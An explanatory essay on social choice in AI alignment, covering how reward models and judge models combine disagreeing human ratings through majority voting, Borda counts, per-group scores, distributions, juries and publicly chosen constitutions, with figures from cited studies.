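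Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. Kenneth Arrow, who founded the modern theory of collective choice, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). Amartya Sen argued for using richer information, such as comparable measures of welfare. People make rough comparisons in everyday life, and few would doubt that losing an income matters more to one person than a slightly preachy chatbot does to another. A developer can make ratings easier to compare by describing each level, such as defining 1 as "I would stop using this chatbot", but people who give the same rating may still differ in how much they would mind.

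The median assumes only that one person's 6 is higher than another's 5, not that the steps between scores are equal. But it doesn't reflect how strongly the minority objects to A.

### Majority cycles

Majority voting doesn't compare people's points, but with three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose users fall into three equal groups, and Response C tells the user to report the friend today. Two of the groups could prefer Response A to B, two could prefer B to C, and two could prefer C to A.

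| Group | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | The less the chatbot directs the user, the better |
| 2 | B, C, A | Users need clear advice, and the friend deserves a warning |
| 3 | C, A, B | A warning would give the friend time to hide the evidence |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two-thirds of users, and every user's ranking is consistent. Whichever response the developer picks, there is another that two-thirds of users prefer.

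Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. If all rankings are equally common, three responses produce a cycle about 9% of the time in a large population. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) extends this kind of result by splitting a larger set into separate groups of three. By that method, 30 responses have at least a 60% chance of containing a cycle. Real opinions are more orderly than random rankings, so these figures are probably too high for most prompts.

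### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. When two or more people rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on where they put Z.
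- **No dictator:** there is no person whose preferences always become the group's.
- **A consistent ranking:** the result puts all the options in order, without cycles.

Majority voting fails only the last condition. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, strengthen the result by showing that a rule meeting the other conditions can produce a cycle through every option.

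One way around this problem is to drop the unrestricted domain, the assumption that people may rank the responses in any order. If everyone placed A, B and C on the same line from least to most directive, and liked responses less the further they were from their favourite, majority voting could not cycle. Group 3 doesn't fit this pattern because it ranks the middle option last. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies restrictions of this kind for ranking models on several benchmarks. A developer can't make users' opinions fit such a pattern, but can check whether they do.

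Graded scores also avoid Arrow's result, because his theorem covers only rankings. Average scores always form a consistent order and respect unanimity. They also satisfy independence, meaning that adding C doesn't change the averages for A and B, but only if people keep their scores for A and B after seeing C. Many people grade on a curve. Averaging also assumes that different people's points are comparable, and it rewards exaggeration. If the majority in the first example gave A a 10 and B a 0, A would win by 6.4 to 3.6.

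### What a reward model learns from people who disagree

Developers often train a reward model, another name for a preference model, on people's choices between pairs of responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't see, such as who made each choice. They prove that the learned scores then rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count:

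$$BC(x) = \text{the average, over the other responses } y, \text{ of } P(x \text{ preferred to } y)$$

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give each response any score.

With only Responses A and B, A wins with a Borda count of 0.6. If we add B−, a slightly worse paraphrase of B, the majority ranks the three responses A, B, B−, and the minority ranks them B, B−, A.

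| Response | Against A | Against B | Against B− | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| B− | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B now beats A, although nobody has changed their mind about either, so the Borda count fails Arrow's independence condition. If the extra response had been a worse paraphrase of A, A would have won by 0.8 to 0.4. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that this weakness matters for language models because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. A reward model's preference can therefore depend on which answer the generator paraphrased. The paper describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

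Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most customers prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave it out, even though it matters a great deal to the students who need it. No training method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. But if hidden differences affect all responses in a similar, random way, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit.

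The Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues mention the standard complaint that this rewards blandness. In the three-group cycle, every response has a Borda count of 0.5, so the reward model would score all three equally, just as it would if nobody cared which response they got.

Judge models have the same problem. In the original Constitutional AI, the preference model wasn't given the principle that had decided each comparison. The principle was therefore hidden context, so in the idealized case the preference model would combine the 16 principles by Borda count. Bai and colleagues weighed the principles against one another in this way without stating a rule for it.

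### A score for each viewpoint

A judge can report one score for each group instead of combining their views. For example, A gets 6 from the majority and 1 from the minority. This no longer produces a single ranking, and someone has to choose the groups.

The judge also has to know what each group thinks. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 open-weight models and 43,402 human ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. When the models weren't told whom to represent, they generally matched White and college-educated raters best. The researchers then told each model to answer as a member of a particular group.

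Asking for a Black person's view made models trained to follow instructions match Black raters less well. On offensiveness, the match worsened by as much as if about 30% of the model's probability had moved one step further from those raters' scores on the five-point scale. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The instruction seems to have triggered a stereotype that certain groups take more offence.

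Larger models were no better at adopting a group's view, although the largest tested had only 70 billion parameters and today's best judges might do better. The results also come from a single collection of English-language ratings. Even so, they are a good reason to check a model's answers against those of real group members before relying on the prompt "answer as a member of group X".

People within a group also disagree. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that predicts the spread of opinion by simulating several perspectives within each group. Using only one perspective per group hurt the predictions most on a set of questions about global opinion, for all four models tested.

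Another approach is to use the judge only to rate specific attributes, then weight those ratings by each group's priorities. Cao and colleagues found some support for this in a small human study. Seven people compared 21 pairs of responses, chosen because judge models disagreed about them. They agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time, but on which response had more of an attribute 92.8% of the time. If this holds more widely, a judge could rate each response's warmth and candor once, and the developer could weight the ratings differently for each group. The weights could come from real people's choices, so the judge wouldn't need to simulate members of each group.

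Developers should validate a judge separately for each group of raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a judge model can stand in for a human rater. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. The paper recommends other versions of the test when each perspective matters.

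### Distributions

A judge can report the whole spread of scores without naming any groups. For Response A, it would report "60% say 6, 40% say 1". This keeps information lost in an average. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated the same comment for offensiveness, and both groups averaged 0.375. The men all chose points near the middle of the scale, while two of the women chose the lowest point and one chose the highest.

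*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges to match the distribution of human ratings, and *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) has the same aim but doesn't retrain the judge. Without such adjustments, judges match that distribution poorly. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) concludes that language models' judgements compress human disagreement, and *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research in which models generally predicted it poorly. The instruction-following models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested tended to put nearly all their probability on one or two of the five ratings.

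A distribution doesn't show who holds each view or whether the same people are unhappy every time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the distribution and keeping information about the evaluators.

A predicted distribution of scores doesn't determine which response to choose. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule, which scores each response near the bottom of its predicted range. In their training data, some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A reward model that predicted distributions did so for 32.1% when responses were compared by their average scores, but for only 13.4% under the cautious rule. Accuracy on helpfulness under the cautious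 rule was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

The cautious rule gives a small group something close to a veto. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the lowest 1% of the range, so in principle 2% of people could block a response that everyone else liked. Such a veto may be right for instructions on making weapons, but it is much harder to defend for advice about a friend.

### Ranking only what everyone agrees on

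A partial order ranks one response above another only if every viewpoint agrees. In the paraphrase example, B ranks above B−, but A is not ranked against either. This gap comes entirely from disagreement between people, unlike the gaps that arise when one person's own values leave two options unranked.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) trains models this way on programming problems, with tests in place of viewpoints. One program ranks above another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. On two of the datasets, 14–23% of groups of eight programs contained a pair that could not be ranked because each program passed a test the other failed. On a third dataset, where each problem had only three tests, the figure was at most about 7%.

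If a judge ranks one response above another only when every viewpoint agrees, the result is a partial order, with some pairs left unranked. People's values could easily leave far more pairs unranked than program tests do. A program that passes one test usually passes others, but two groups may want opposite things from a chatbot. If five viewpoints ordered pairs independently, they would all agree on only about 6% of them. A partial order works best for ruling out responses that nobody wants.

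A developer could also keep every response that enough people accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the year of Malaysia's independence as its motivating example. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed. In the study, 20 Malaysians rated responses to 107 prompts, with three people accepting or rejecting each of three responses per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so picking one winner would discard a response that most raters accepted.

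This shows that raters often find several responses acceptable, but it isn't strong evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority accepted.

When several responses remain, the chatbot can pick one at random. Halpern and colleagues describe a voting method called maximal lotteries, which picks the response that beats every other by majority vote, if there is one, and otherwise randomizes. In the three-group cycle, it would pick A, B and C a third of the time each. The drawback is that two users with the same question may get opposite advice.

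### Juries

Jury Learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, reaches a decision when raters disagree by having the developer specify the mix of people on a jury. A model predicts how each juror would label an item, and the verdict comes with a description of whose judgments it reflects.

The makeup of the jury can reverse the result. A jury of 11 drawn at random from the users in the first example picks Response A about 75% of the time. If the developer reserves six seats for the minority, the jury always picks B. Reserving seats can make sense when a question affects one group much more than others, but the developer has to justify it. The method also relies on accurate predictions of individual people, and models often fail to predict even groups.

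*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses a separate jury of judge models for each item, chosen by their predicted reliability on that item. Juries succeeded more often when their members had high predicted reliability, and failed when even the best available judges did poorly. This method suits checkable tasks, such as judging whether an answer is faithful to its sources. When a principle is contested, measuring reliability by agreement with the majority would tend to keep dissenters off the jury.

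### Principles chosen by the public

People who disagree about responses may still agree on principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Moderators reduced 1,127 statements to 275. Software then divided the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and the researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

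$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

This score is the share of one group that agrees with a statement multiplied by the share of the other. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the statement scores only 0.475. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees. The researchers set the cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude.

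Researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers did not measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The formula requires more than a majority, because either group can block a statement. But a minority can do so only if the software identifies it as a separate cluster from its votes. With five groups, a statement that 85% of each group supported would score only 0.44.

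A more basic limit is that a rule can win broad support because it leaves the hard choices open. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to resolve any conflicts between them. Nearly everyone might vote for both "respect the user's autonomy" and "avoid harm to others", but the choice between Responses A, B and C depends on how much weight each principle gets.

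Grounded Constitutional AI starts with people's written reasons for preferring certain responses and their general statements about how AI should behave. A language model turns these into candidate principles and summarizes similar ones. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, showed 51 people a ten-principle constitution made this way and another inferred from preferences without the reasons. Forty-one preferred the grounded constitution for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Twenty-five rated it higher on whether a diverse community could accept it, 10 rated the other higher and 16 rated them equal. The published 71% win rate for this last comparison excludes the ties.

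When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, the grounded ones did no better and scored slightly lower on fairness. People may have been responding to the constitution's overall coverage, especially of safety and accuracy. Bell and colleagues call their constitutions candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify before anyone uses them.

### The case for a single number

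Group scores, distributions and partial orders can all inform the choice of a response, but each needs a further rule to select one. If the developer doesn't state that rule, the training method will supply one, as it does with the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the task as choosing a principled way to combine people's views rather than finding a single true preference.

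A single number produced by a published rule has an advantage, because people can dispute the rule. Suppose a developer announces that it averages ratings from a random sample of users, counts everyone equally, and rejects any response that more than a third of them rate below 3. A critic can object to the cut-off or the sample, recalculate the scores, and show which results would change. The rule rejects Response A in the first example, and the 60% who preferred A can see why, though they may still think the result is unfair.

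How much disagreement a single number hides also depends on what the number is used for. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared experts' and crowdworkers' preferences on 2,885 pairs of responses where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups preferred opposite responses in 9.2% of the pairs, but they ranked the six tested models in the same order. Some of that 9.2% is probably ordinary variation between individuals, since each group had only two raters per pair.

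The identical rankings also involved some luck. Jha estimates that changing the pool would reorder at least one model 28% of the time with six models, and 86% of the time with ten. A single number is therefore fairly safe for telling apart a few models of clearly different quality, but much riskier as a training label for an individual response.
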